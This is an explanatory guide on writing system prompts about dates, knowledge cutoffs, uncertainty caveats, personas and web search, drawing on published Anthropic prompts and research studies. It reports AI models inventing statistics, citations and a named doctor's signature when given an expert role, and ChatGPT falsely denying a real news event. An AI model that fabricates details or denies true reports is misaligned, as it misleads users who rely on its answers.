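The choice also affects how the assistant responds to a user's report of an event. Suppose the model gives the event a 50% chance of being real before checking its memory, and its accuracy for a month is the chance that it would remember a real event from that month. If it has no record of an April event, the probability falls to about 17%. For a June event, it falls only to 37%, which is far too high for the assistant to deny that the event happened. A prompt that gives August as the cutoff encourages the model to treat the missing April and June records the same way.

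Researchers who test forecasting need to err toward a later cutoff, because they want events the model can't already know about. Paleka and colleagues advise them to leave a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. In this example, they would use events from well after August, while the assistant's prompt gives April.

A developer building a tax adviser should repeat the test with tax questions. There may be only ten usable tax changes a month, which widens the margin of error at 80% accuracy from 11 points to 25. Pooling five months of questions brings it back to 11 points but locates the cutoff only to within a five-month block, so the developer should use the start of that block.

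## Writing the system prompt: dates, cutoffs and the wording of caveats

Once a developer has measured where a model's knowledge ends, the quickest way to give the model that date is to put it in the system prompt, because changing a prompt needs no retraining. Anthropic's archive of prompts for the Claude apps goes back to July 2024 and dates each version, so it shows how the company has reworded its instructions about recent events. The changes suggest which problems Anthropic was trying to fix, but it publishes no test results with the prompts, so readers can't tell from the archive whether the new wording worked.

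### Two years of rewording

In July 2024, Anthropic told Claude 3 Opus to answer as a highly informed person from August 2023 would if talking to someone from the current date. If a reply gave many precise details about a very obscure subject, Claude was to end it with a short reminder that it "may hallucinate", a term Anthropic expected users to understand. Anthropic defined obscure information as information unlikely to appear on the internet more than once or twice. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from a similar class of facts, those that appear exactly once in the training text.

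The table shows some of the later changes.

| Date of prompt | Model | Cutoff given | Instruction on doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | End with a warning after precise details on an obscure subject |
| September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | Never call a reported recent event unverified or a rumour |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | Keep caveats to one sentence |
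| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | End of October 2024 | Give the hallucination warning for very recent events too |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | End of January 2025 | Give officeholders as of the cutoff and mention that they may have changed |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | Admit any lack of certainty and point to web search |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | End of June 2026 | Mark an unverified detail where it appears |
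| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | Never give a child's medicine dose from memory |

Anthropic probably added the September 2024 rule because replies had cast doubt on true reports, though it gives no reason. In October, its prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku also barred the model from implying that a recent event had only "allegedly" happened. By November, the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also allowed the model to discuss such an event as the user described it, without confirming or denying it.

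Besides the one-sentence limit, Claude 3.5 Haiku was not to mention both its cutoff and its possible mistakes in the same reply. That keeps answers short, but some answers need both warnings. For example, if Claude's information about a little-known regulation may be both wrong and out of date, the user has to check what the rule said and whether it still applies.

Anthropic has also changed its instructions on citations. In 2024 it let Claude 3.5 Sonnet cite papers and books as long as it warned that the citations might be hallucinated. In February 2025 it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to avoid naming specific works on niche topics, which prevents invented titles but also excludes real ones.

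The 1 September system prompt for Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), has a more precise rule. If Claude can't verify a web address, figure, name or other fact, it should say so when it states that detail. If it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know. Under the 2024 rule, a reply with twelve figures would end in one general warning, and the reader would have to guess which figures were doubtful.

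The wording still leaves Claude a lot to interpret. Without a search tool, Claude can't verify anything, even the year the Berlin Wall fell, so the rule works only if Claude takes "cannot verify" to mean "has reason to doubt".

Anthropic hasn't added this rule to every recent prompt. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) leaves it out of the cutoff instructions, although that version is from 9 November, more than two months later. Under the same page's rule on children's medicines, Claude should look up the product's label when someone asks about an over-the-counter medicine. If it can't find the label, it should send the person to the printed dosing chart, a pharmacist or a doctor. Here Anthropic prefers abstention to a flagged guess, which makes sense because a small dosing error can seriously harm an infant.

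By 9 November, Anthropic had also shortened the cutoff instructions for Opus 4.7 from about 250 words to 140, while keeping nearly all of April's rules (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, 2026). In April, Claude had to say so whenever it was not "absolutely certain" that something it recalled was true and relevant. The newer version drops "absolutely", which, taken literally, would have called for a caveat on almost every fact.

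### What each clause does

A model has no clock, so the system prompt gives it the current date. In the prompts for the Claude 3 models, the date came near the beginning. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that it appears once in Fable 5.1's prompt, a few lines from the end. He thinks this position makes sense for caching. A company can save the model's processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it in other conversations, but only up to the first difference. If the date came first, the model would have to process the whole prompt again whenever the date changed.

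If the prompt also gives the training cutoff, the model can estimate how old its information is. By 9 November 2026, just over nine months had passed since Opus 4.7's cutoff. If one in four heads of government leaves office each year, about a fifth of the names it learned would be wrong by then. A clause that calls for the same caution throughout a model's deployment would be too strict at first and too lax later.

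Anthropic's early system prompts gave the month when Claude's knowledge base was last updated. Since Sonnet 4 in May 2025, they have given a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date after which Claude can't answer reliably. That is closer to an effective cutoff, but a developer should still test it, because Pęzik and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's accuracy fell in December 2024, before the January 2025 date in its prompt.

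The instruction to answer like an informed person from the past replaces a long list of rules. Someone who had spent nine months without news would talk about the Roman Empire as usual, but might say "last I heard" before naming a prime minister. The comparison fails for the last few months before the cutoff. A person remembers last month's news better than last year's, but a model has usually seen less text about those final months than about earlier ones, so a model that imitates the person too closely will be overconfident about them.

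The neither-confirm-nor-deny clause guards against false denials and elaborating on a hoax. In the prompt for Sonnet 4, Anthropic said that Claude "can't know either way" about events after its cutoff. By February 2026 it had changed this to "often can't know". The difference matters when a claim about a recent event conflicts with an older fact. If a user reports that a politician who died in 1990 won an election last month, Claude can reject the report without recent news.

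In its system prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to mention its cutoff only when it is relevant. This prevents warnings about the capital of France, but another line in the same prompts encourages caveats. It tells Claude to say when its knowledge "could be superseded" and direct the person to web search, and that applies to almost any fact about the present. A developer who wants fewer needless caveats should name the kinds of fact that change often, such as prices and officeholders, as Anthropic does in a separate line about current events.

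Suggesting a web search gives the user a way to resolve the doubt. However, Anthropic also tells Opus 4.7 to suggest a search for "newer information" when it isn't certain of something it recalls. That suggestion won't help a user who wants to know what year an old bridge opened.

### Putting recent facts in the prompt

A developer can also tell the model about events that its training text doesn't cover. Opus 5's prompt includes a notice about two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on 9 June 2026 and suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. All of this happened after Opus 5's cutoff at the end of May.

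Without the notice, Opus 5 could follow its cutoff rules and still tell a customer that it couldn't say whether Anthropic had withdrawn its own product. Willison describes the notice as a way to keep Claude from giving wrong answers about the export controls.

In the notice, Anthropic lists the events and explains that they happened after the training text ended, so Claude knows of them only from this notice. Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the events if asked and not to deny that the suspension happened. It also links to its public statement and warns that the situation may have changed since, so Claude should search for newer information if it can. Claude can therefore be definite about the June events while remaining cautious about what followed.

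An older example shows why the date of a supplied fact matters. In May 2025, Anthropic's system prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election and was "the current president". The prompt gave the date of his inauguration but no date after which Claude should check whether he was still in office. The wording "president as of May 2025" would have avoided this problem.

The election and the inauguration both happened before the cutoff stated in the same prompt. Anthropic may have included them because the training text contained far more about the previous president, or because so little of it covered the final weeks before the cutoff. A developer who finds that a model gets an important fact from those weeks wrong can also state the correct fact in the system prompt.

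Facts in the system prompt can also override old information that is common in the training text. Anthropic tells recent Claude models not to recommend the helpline of NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, because the helpline has permanently closed. Its number appeared on web pages for years as a recommended resource, so a general warning about recent events would probably not stop Claude from giving it.

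The facts in a prompt go out of date too. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 named Fable 5.1 as one of the company's most recent models. Ten days later, the company had to replace it with Fable 5.2. A developer should keep the list of supplied facts short, date each one, and assign someone to update it. Even an up-to-date list covers only the questions the developer expects.

### What the published prompts leave out

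Anthropic states that these prompts apply to Claude's apps but not the API, so developers who build on the API have to write the clauses themselves. Copying Anthropic's text is a reasonable start, but it needs changes. Software must replace the date placeholder in every conversation. The cutoff date must be the one for the model in use, and advice to turn on web search will confuse people if the product has no search. If users can switch models mid-conversation, the developer should also mention this in the prompt. Anthropic tells Claude that earlier messages giving a different cutoff may be correct, because another model may have written them.

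Even for the apps, the published text is only part of what Claude receives. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt does not mention. The model described the rules for using the tool and said that they came from a separate block of instructions, and that other blocks cover memory, web search and citations. A model's account of its own prompt is not proof, but Claude did know about a tool missing from the published prompt. Anthropic's rules for using search results may therefore be unpublished too.

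Other companies have published less about their chat products. xAI began posting prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub in May 2025. Willison (2026) overlooked this when he wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat systems. OpenAI has released base instructions for Codex, its coding tool, but these do not show what ChatGPT receives.

For OpenAI's models, outsiders therefore rely partly on accounts such as dmarkin's, which described a built-in prompt that gave GPT-5.4 the wrong cutoff. When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its prompt had a rule against denying recent events. The model may have failed to follow such a rule, or there may have been no rule and adding one might have helped.

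### Whether instructions improve the flags

*MetaFaith* tested whether prompts can make a model's wording match its confidence, across a range of models, question sets and prompting strategies. Standard prompts for expressing uncertainty helped only marginally. New prompts inspired by metacognition, the human ability to monitor one's own thinking, improved the match by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time.

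The 61% gain is the best result, not the average. It would raise a score of 0.5, the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence, to about 0.8. The results suggest that a prompt can do more than add hedges, because the measure also penalises hedging on answers the model gives consistently. They also suggest that telling a model to express uncertainty is not enough.

However, even a model with a perfect score on this measure could be confidently wrong about recent events. If its training text ended before an election, it may name the previous president on every repeat run, and it then scores higher for naming him without a hedge. The prompt has to give the model a reason to doubt its answer by telling it that time has passed since the cutoff.

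There is less evidence on prompts that state a date or a cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a small model learned to repeat the year in its prompt but rarely changed its verb tenses to match. The instruction to answer like an informed person from the past may help, because it tells the model to use the date when answering. Anthropic's prompts offer no evidence either way.

The cutoff date stated in a prompt can change a model's answers. In Paleka and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave a date for a meeting it had earlier found no record of, after its stated cutoff was moved by one month. dmarkin's account of GPT-5.4 describes a similar effect. Each model's training stayed the same, so the prompt changed only the answers it gave. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but they are a reason to test the date in a prompt as carefully as the instructions around it.

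The same instruction can also affect models very differently. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to admit when it didn't know an answer, yet GPT-4o declined nearly every question after the last break in its scores, while Gemma 3 4B attempted most of them. The researchers did not run the questions without the instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. But it shows that a developer can't assume an instruction will work as well on a small model as on a large one. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Kalai despite an instruction to answer only if it knew.

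A developer who compares two prompts by counting hedges, or by the share of wrong answers that carry one, can see either measure improve while the hedges become less useful. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the developer tries three prompts that change only the hedges.

| Prompt | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Error rate with a flag | Error rate without a flag |
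|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 50% | 17% |
| "Always warn that you may be wrong" | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Flag only specified kinds of doubt | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 64% | 8% |

The second prompt catches the most errors, but users learn nothing from its flags because flagged and unflagged answers are both wrong 20% of the time. The third prompt hedges less and catches two fewer errors, but its flagged answers are more likely wrong than right, and users can rely on most of the unflagged ones.

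### Revising a weak clause

Take the developer who measured an effective cutoff of April 2025 for a model with a stated cutoff of August. A first draft of the prompt might read:

> You are a knowledgeable assistant. Your training data ends in August 2025. Always remind users that your information may be out of date. Do not hallucinate. If a user mentions an event you do not recognise, tell them it is unverified.

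A better version would be:

> Today's date is [filled in by the software]. Your knowledge is reliable through April 2025 and patchy for a few months after that. State settled facts plainly. If an answer depends on something that changes often, such as a price, a law or an officeholder, give your latest information with its date and say it may have changed. If you are unsure of a name, number or date, say so next to that detail. If you have no basis for one, say you don't know. If a user reports an event from after April 2025 that you have no record of, do not confirm or deny it from memory. Search if you can; otherwise say you can't tell. Label predictions as predictions. Mention your cutoff only when it affects the answer.

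The first draft gave no current date, so the model might have assumed that its training text had just ended. It also gave the stated cutoff, which would have made the model more likely to treat June and July as well covered. The word "patchy" is there because the model still got 33 of 50 questions about May right. The model can use what it learned about that month without treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

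The wording "Always remind users" would have made the assistant add the same warning to answers about the Berlin Wall and the price of petrol. The revision specifies which facts change and requires a date for them, which is more informative than a general warning that things may have changed. It also has a separate instruction for uncertain details, because a model can recall a figure from 1934 as poorly as one from last year.

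The instruction "Do not hallucinate" specifies a result without explaining how to achieve it. A model that can't tell an invented birthday from a remembered one can't follow it. The two replacement sentences won't give the model that ability, but they explain what to do when it is uncertain.

Calling an unfamiliar event "unverified" suggests that the user may have fallen for a rumour. In September 2024, Anthropic told Claude not to use the word for events after its cutoff. The new rule applies only to events after April 2025, so if someone claims that US forces captured Maduro in 2015, the model can still answer that they didn't.

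The revision contains no sample caveat for the model to copy. Willison gave Fable 5.1 a request used as an example in its prompt, for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog, and got the example reply back almost word for word, including an offer to draw a skateboarding axolotl. Requests that don't match the example exactly might not have the same effect, but a model with one sample caveat in its prompt might still repeat it whenever a question mentions a recent date.

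## Keeping a persona from turning guesses into facts

Many products give the model a role in the system prompt, and that role can conflict with the prompt's other instructions. Readers expect an expert to cite figures, so a model playing a market analyst is likely to produce some whether or not it has them. A character described as confident rarely says "I think". A Victorian physician's knowledge has different limits from the model's. Anthropic's early instruction to answer like an informed person from the cutoff date is also a role, but it should make the model more careful.

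A role adds nothing to what the model learned in training. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert roles on nine open models, using 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of tasks with moderately specialised roles, such as an expert in ancient history. With roles in very narrow fields, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. An expert role is therefore little reason for a model to express more confidence in its answers.

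### The same task with and without a role

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, started from real conversations in which a user had assigned a role and a task. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role. For example, one asked for Python code to detect sepsis in patients with brain injuries, and the other asked for the same code "as a data scientist". Both versions contained one to three rules that software can check, such as a ban on commas or an exact number of sentences. Another model then played the user for up to five turns. Each of the eight models tested produced about 1,340 pairs of conversations.

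A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored the replies against checklists that did not mention the role. Its non-fabrication score falls when a reply includes specific details, such as statistics, citations, web addresses or named institutions, without support from the conversation. The table's last two columns give changes as percentages of the judge's five-point scale.

| Model | All rules followed, no role | All rules followed, with role | Change in non-fabrication | Change in expert depth |
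|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | −2.45 | +19.81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | −1.60 | +18.45 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +0.05 (not significant) | +19.61 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | −0.67 (not significant) | +19.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.91 | +7.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.95 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | −1.59 | +10.54 |
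| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | −0.84 | +1.02 (not significant) |

The clearest result is that rule-following fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. This measure doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and adjusting for the length of the replies barely changed the result. In one case, a user asked for a search pattern that would find mentions of a "13th month salary" in German text, and told the model not to use commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction and an explanation, which used four commas between them, and noted that the pattern itself had none.

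Ji and colleagues did not test instructions to flag doubtful claims, but compliance fell most for rules that govern the body of the text, such as required words and word limits. An instruction like "say so next to any figure you are unsure of" also governs the body of the text, so a developer should check that the model still follows it once it has a role.

The evidence on fabrication is much weaker. According to the paper's abstract, personas increase unsupported detail by making replies more elaborate. Non-fabrication scores fell significantly in five of the eight models, by at most about an eighth of a point on the five-point scale. GPT-5.4's score rose by a small but statistically significant amount. In the Qwen models, the fall disappeared when the researchers compared replies of similar length, so the role seems to have lowered the score by making answers longer, which left more room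 for unsupported details.

Other checks suggest a somewhat larger effect. When the judge compared the two replies side by side on non-fabrication, it preferred the reply written with the role in only 22% to 36% of comparisons. This test covered six models and left out GPT-5.4, the only model with a significant rise. The researchers also had four judges rescore 200 pairs from Qwen3.5-397B. All four found a fall, ranging from 0.02 points with the original judge to 0.20 points with Claude Opus 4.8.

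None of the judges looked anything up, so a correct statistic recalled from memory can lose marks and a vague false statement can pass. The study therefore supports the claim that a role often leads to longer replies with slightly more unsupported detail, but it doesn't show that a role makes a model's statements less true.

The details that failed were the kind readers associate with expertise. The researchers sorted 321 failures by hand and found that a third were statistics and a quarter were named people, products or institutions. In the most extreme example, a user asked for a long medical case study of a woman called Patricia Bertier. The model declined when it had no role, but when given the role of "medical researcher" it supplied joint angles from X-rays, a journal article by "Smith, J. A., & Doe, R. L." and the signature of a named doctor. Its non-fabrication score dropped from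 5.0 to 2.6 while its score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 5.0, so a developer who measured only how expert the replies seem would count this one as a success.

### More confidence without more accuracy

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how a role affects the confidence a model reports. They showed GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B sets of ten science questions and asked how many they could answer correctly. All three gave higher estimates as an "expert" and lower ones as a "layman", although their accuracy was about the same. The models' estimates also followed stereotypes, with less confidence as a woman than as other genders, and more as a middle-aged person than as someone younger or older.

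These models date from 2024, and the study measured a number rather than the wording of an answer. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) seems to point the other way, reporting that expert roles led to longer answers with more cautious language, more technical depth and less clarity.

The two findings are compatible. A model can report high confidence and still write like a careful consultant, with phrases such as "conditions may vary" and "seek professional advice". The 2026 study links the gains in depth mainly to changes in style. If the caution is also part of an expert's style, it will appear whether or not the answer is a guess, and the reader can't use it to decide which figure to check.

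Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o estimated its accuracy better when asked to do so before answering. It got about a third of expert-level chemistry questions right. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 48.5 points when it gave an answer and a confidence figure together, but by 16.1 when it estimated its score first, without answering. A developer could ask for such an estimate outside the role and use it to decide how firmly the character should speak, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

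A change of wording can also make a model get a question wrong when it is able to answer correctly. For *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues asked three small open models each question six times and kept the questions that a model got right every time. They then put new text in front of those questions. In the "persona" version, this text gave the person asking a role, such as a nervous grandmother or a bartender, and the models got between 4.1% and 12.6% of the questions wrong.

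The models still got 4.0% to 11.9% wrong when the added text told them to be accurate and truthful, so the grandmother was not the main cause of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the original test and the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "meticulously accurate". The experiment shows that a model's answer can change with the text around a question, which is a reason to run each test question under several wordings. It did not test what happens when the assistant has the role.

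### Characters with their own present

Some characters live at a particular moment in a story or in history, and *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models playing such characters could keep to that moment. It used 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Hunger Games*, and placed each at a fixed point in the plot. A first-year Harry shouldn't be able to name his future wife. Hermione on Christmas Day of that year should know that she wasn't there when Harry received his Invisibility Cloak, while Ron should remember seeing it. Other questions contained an error for the character to correct, such as asking Harry how he joined Slytherin, a house he was never in.

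The researchers built 10,895 test items and found frequent errors in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the leading models of the time. In their example, a fifth-year Harry mentions his future marriage to Ginny Weasley. They reduced such errors with a method that first checks whether an event lies in the character's future and whether the character was present, then writes the reply. Stronger models have long since replaced these two, but in 2026 van Adrichem and colleagues found a related weakness, the mismatch between stated year and verb tense.

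Pretending not to know is also a different skill from admitting ignorance. The model has read how Harry's story ends and has to withhold it, whereas an assistant asked about last month may not know what happened. In one sample answer, a first-year Harry denies that he and Ron failed to get through the barrier at King's Cross, which happens in his second year. He is right to deny it because he would remember it if it had happened to him. An assistant has no such grounds for denying an event after its cutoff, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture. A developer who uses character dialogues as examples should keep this kind of denial out of the assistant's answers about real news.

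### A direction for making things up

Developers with access to a model's internals can also look for fabrication there. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe and extend persona vectors, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. The developer writes five pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model to show a trait, such as inventing information, and the other tells it not to. The model answers the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two groups:

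v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

How far a new reply's activations lie along v gives a rough measure of the trait. To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of v while it writes:

steered activation = activation + α × v.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Izawa and colleagues tested this with six traits, including hallucination, on two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. Strong steering made the text incoherent, and strengthening a trait did this sooner than suppressing it. Steering only three attention heads, small components that move information between words, did less damage than steering the model's main stream of activations.

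Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. This suggests that the hallucination vector affects what the model recalls, while the others mostly affect its manner. However, hallucinations lower the coherence score by definition, which explains some of the loss of coherence for that trait.

The vector also comes from replies the model gave when instructed to invent things. A model playing an analyst may not show the same pattern of activations when it makes up a figure because an analyst would normally have one. Developers who use a model through an API usually can't see its activations, so most have to control fabrication through the wording of the role.

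### Writing the role

The role should set the assistant's voice without changing its standards of evidence. A prompt can specify vocabulary, humour, sentence length and the subjects a character notices first. It should leave out descriptions such as "never hedges", "always has the latest figures" and "famous for bold predictions", because the model can only match them by inventing things. The prompt should also state that the role changes how the assistant speaks and gives it no extra information.

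A persona should have as few decorative details as possible. A tax adviser persona doesn't need a hobby, for example, though a brand mascot does need its name. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could cut a model's accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases.

The character also needs a way to admit ignorance, or the model will have to choose between staying in character and telling the truth. A ship's captain can say that his charts stop in April, and a brisk analyst can say "I don't have those numbers." But the admission has to be true of the assistant. It shouldn't explain the gap with an invented event ("I was on holiday last week") or promise help that may not exist ("my colleague is checking"). Because models tend to copy sample lines, the prompt should instead require the admission to state what is missing,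 from which date, and where the user could find it.

The assistant should leave the role for a sentence or two when the user sincerely asks whether something is true, or seems about to act on a statement that belongs to the fiction. For example, an assistant playing a Victorian physician in a museum app can recommend mercury to a visitor who is playing along. If the visitor asks what to give a feverish child tonight, the assistant should drop the character and direct them to a pharmacist or doctor.

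The prompt for a character from the past needs two dates. The character's date determines what it may mention, and the model's training cutoff determines what the assistant can vouch for when it steps out of character. If the prompt gives only the character's date, a model playing a doctor in 1890 might treat 1890 as the present when a visitor sincerely asks about current medicine.

### A market analyst asked about last week

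Suppose a developer uses the model with an effective cutoff of April 2025 to build an investment app without web search. The first version of the role is:

> You are a senior market analyst with 25 years on the trading floor. You are known for decisive calls, and you always back them with current figures.

On 10 November 2025, a user asks why copper fell last week. The model might reply, "Copper dropped 4.1% as warehouse stocks rose for a sixth day, and two major banks cut their forecasts. Expect more weakness." Everything in this reply is invented, including the fall, which the model accepted from the question. The forecast is based on these invented events. The statistic and the appeal to unnamed banks resemble the failures that Ji and colleagues classified.

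The developer could keep the voice and replace the rest:

> Speak as a market analyst who is brisk, plain and interested in causes. The role changes how you speak but gives you no extra information. State a price, percentage, quotation or bank forecast only if the user supplied it or you recall it well, and give its date. If you have no data for the period, say so before you explain. You may then describe what usually moves such a price, but present this as general background, not as an account of that period. Label forecasts as forecasts and say what they are based on. If the user is deciding whether to trade, leave the role briefly and say what information you don't have.

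With this version, a good reply would be: "I don't have last week's prices, so I can't confirm the drop or tell you what caused it. Copper tends to fall when Chinese construction slows, the dollar strengthens or stocks build up. If you send me the daily closes and the headlines you've seen, I'll go through them with you." The reply still sounds like an analyst and tells the user which causes to look into, and it would be accurate whatever happened that week.

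The middle sentence is the risky one. If the model added "so weak Chinese demand is the likely culprit", it would be using background knowledge to explain a week it has no data on. The model should keep the same standard in later turns. If the user pastes in prices that show a 4% fall, the model can treat the fall as given, but it can't tell the cause from the prices alone.

Suppose the user then asks, "So should I sell?" The assistant should step out of the role and say that it is an AI system and has no market data since spring, so it can't judge whether this is a good time to sell. It can then go back to the analyst's voice and discuss how much of the user's savings is in copper, which doesn't require recent news.

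### Running the questions twice

To find out what the role changes, the developer should ask the same questions with and without it, keeping the date, cutoff and flagging rules identical. The questions should cover settled facts as well as recent events, because a role that adds cautious language everywhere will do well on a test that covers only recent events.

In an invented example, the developer asks 60 questions about events after the cutoff and counts the replies that state an unsupported detail without a flag. There are 6 without the role and 15 with it. Four questions fail both times, so 11 fail only with the role and 2 fail only without it. If the role made no difference, each of those 13 questions would be equally likely to fall on either side. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would be

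2 × (78 + 13 + 1) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.022,

or about 2%. The role is probably causing some of the failures. The comparison would be less sensitive if the developer used different questions for each version, because some questions invite invention more than others.

The developer should also record the length of each reply. If the extra failures occur mainly in long replies, shorter ones may solve the problem. The developer can request shorter replies in the prompt, but word limits were among the rules that models with a role broke most often, so the software should check the length as well.

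If the role still causes failures, the developer can split the work into two steps. The model first answers without the role, then gets a second request to rewrite the answer in the character's voice without adding facts. Software can compare the names and numbers in the two versions and reject a rewrite that contains new ones. This method requires an extra request and won't catch anything the model invented in the first answer.

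A role that passes needs retesting when the developer changes the model or rewrites the prompt. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 57 personal attributes changed the answers of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The patterns in one model did little to predict the effects in another. When the wording changed, new measurements predicted the effects better than the old pattern did in all six model pairs tested. Changing the examples often did less harm to the predictions. The study's questions concerned opinions and decisions, so the results may not carry over to factual answers. Still, it is better to rerun 60 questions than to learn from customers that the analyst has started quoting prices again.

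## Deciding when to search and how to report what is found

The market analyst in the last example had no way to look up copper prices. With web search, the assistant could have found them. To use search well, an assistant has to notice that a question depends on recent facts, search for them, judge the sources, and state the answer with its date and source. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a reply that sounds as reliable as a correct one.

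### Noticing that a question needs a search

When ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured, WIRED called the error "expected behavior" because of the model's cutoff. The Tow Center disagreed in CJR. It repeated the question two days later, and ChatGPT found the answer by searching. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in those two days, so the cutoff was probably the same both times and can't explain why the answers differed. The Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decides when to search. It calls this a product defect because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search based on what the user asks.

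The Tow Center has the better argument. Claude found reports of the capture on the first morning, so a search by ChatGPT would probably have found them too. However, the Tow Center's test repeated one question only once, and by 5 January the story had far more coverage than on that first morning. WIRED's explanation would be right for a model with no search tool.

Searching costs money and slows the reply, so assistants don't search every time. An automated routing system estimates from the question and its context whether a search is needed, and companies don't disclose how their systems work. A spokesperson for Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, that means the system gave the question fewer computing resources, and the answer may have relied on old data. A model can't assess a surprising claim about the past few days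 from memory, so such a claim should make a search more likely, not less.

Later evidence fits the Tow Center's account. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, but some presented old information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. When Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Inconsistent decisions about when to search would produce this pattern, but so could random variation in how models word their answers.

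A developer can decide which questions justify a search by estimating what it would gain:

benefit of searching = (P(wrong from memory) − P(wrong after searching)) × harm of an error.

In the earlier example, about 30% of the heads of government a model had learned were out of date fifteen months after its cutoff. Suppose searching cuts this to 5%. It then prevents 25 errors over 100 such questions, which easily justifies a few seconds' delay. But searching would add errors on a question like what year the Berlin Wall fell, where the model's memory might be wrong 0.1% of the time and a search, which occasionally picks up an inaccurate web page, might be wrong 0.5% of the time.

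### Searching when it can't help

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examines searches that can't improve the reply. The researchers assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions have unknown answers ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others leave out necessary context, such as which Georgia the user means when asking for its capital. Nine models answered the questions with and without search. On the unanswerable questions, a judge model gave credit for abstention, which included asking for clarification or expressing doubt without committing to an answer.

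With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. For most models, the loss was small compared with the gain in correct answers.

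The gain would probably be larger for recent events, since few of the answerable questions can have depended on recent facts. In a further test of six models, the researchers replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, and accuracy on those questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%.

Searching also made correct replies more expensive. The researchers measured

cost per correct reply = Σ(tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / number of correct replies.

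On average this doubled, from 382 to 765. For one model, o4-mini, they varied the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. The first search improved its answers substantially, and accuracy peaked at about seven searches. Abstention kept getting worse as the limit rose.

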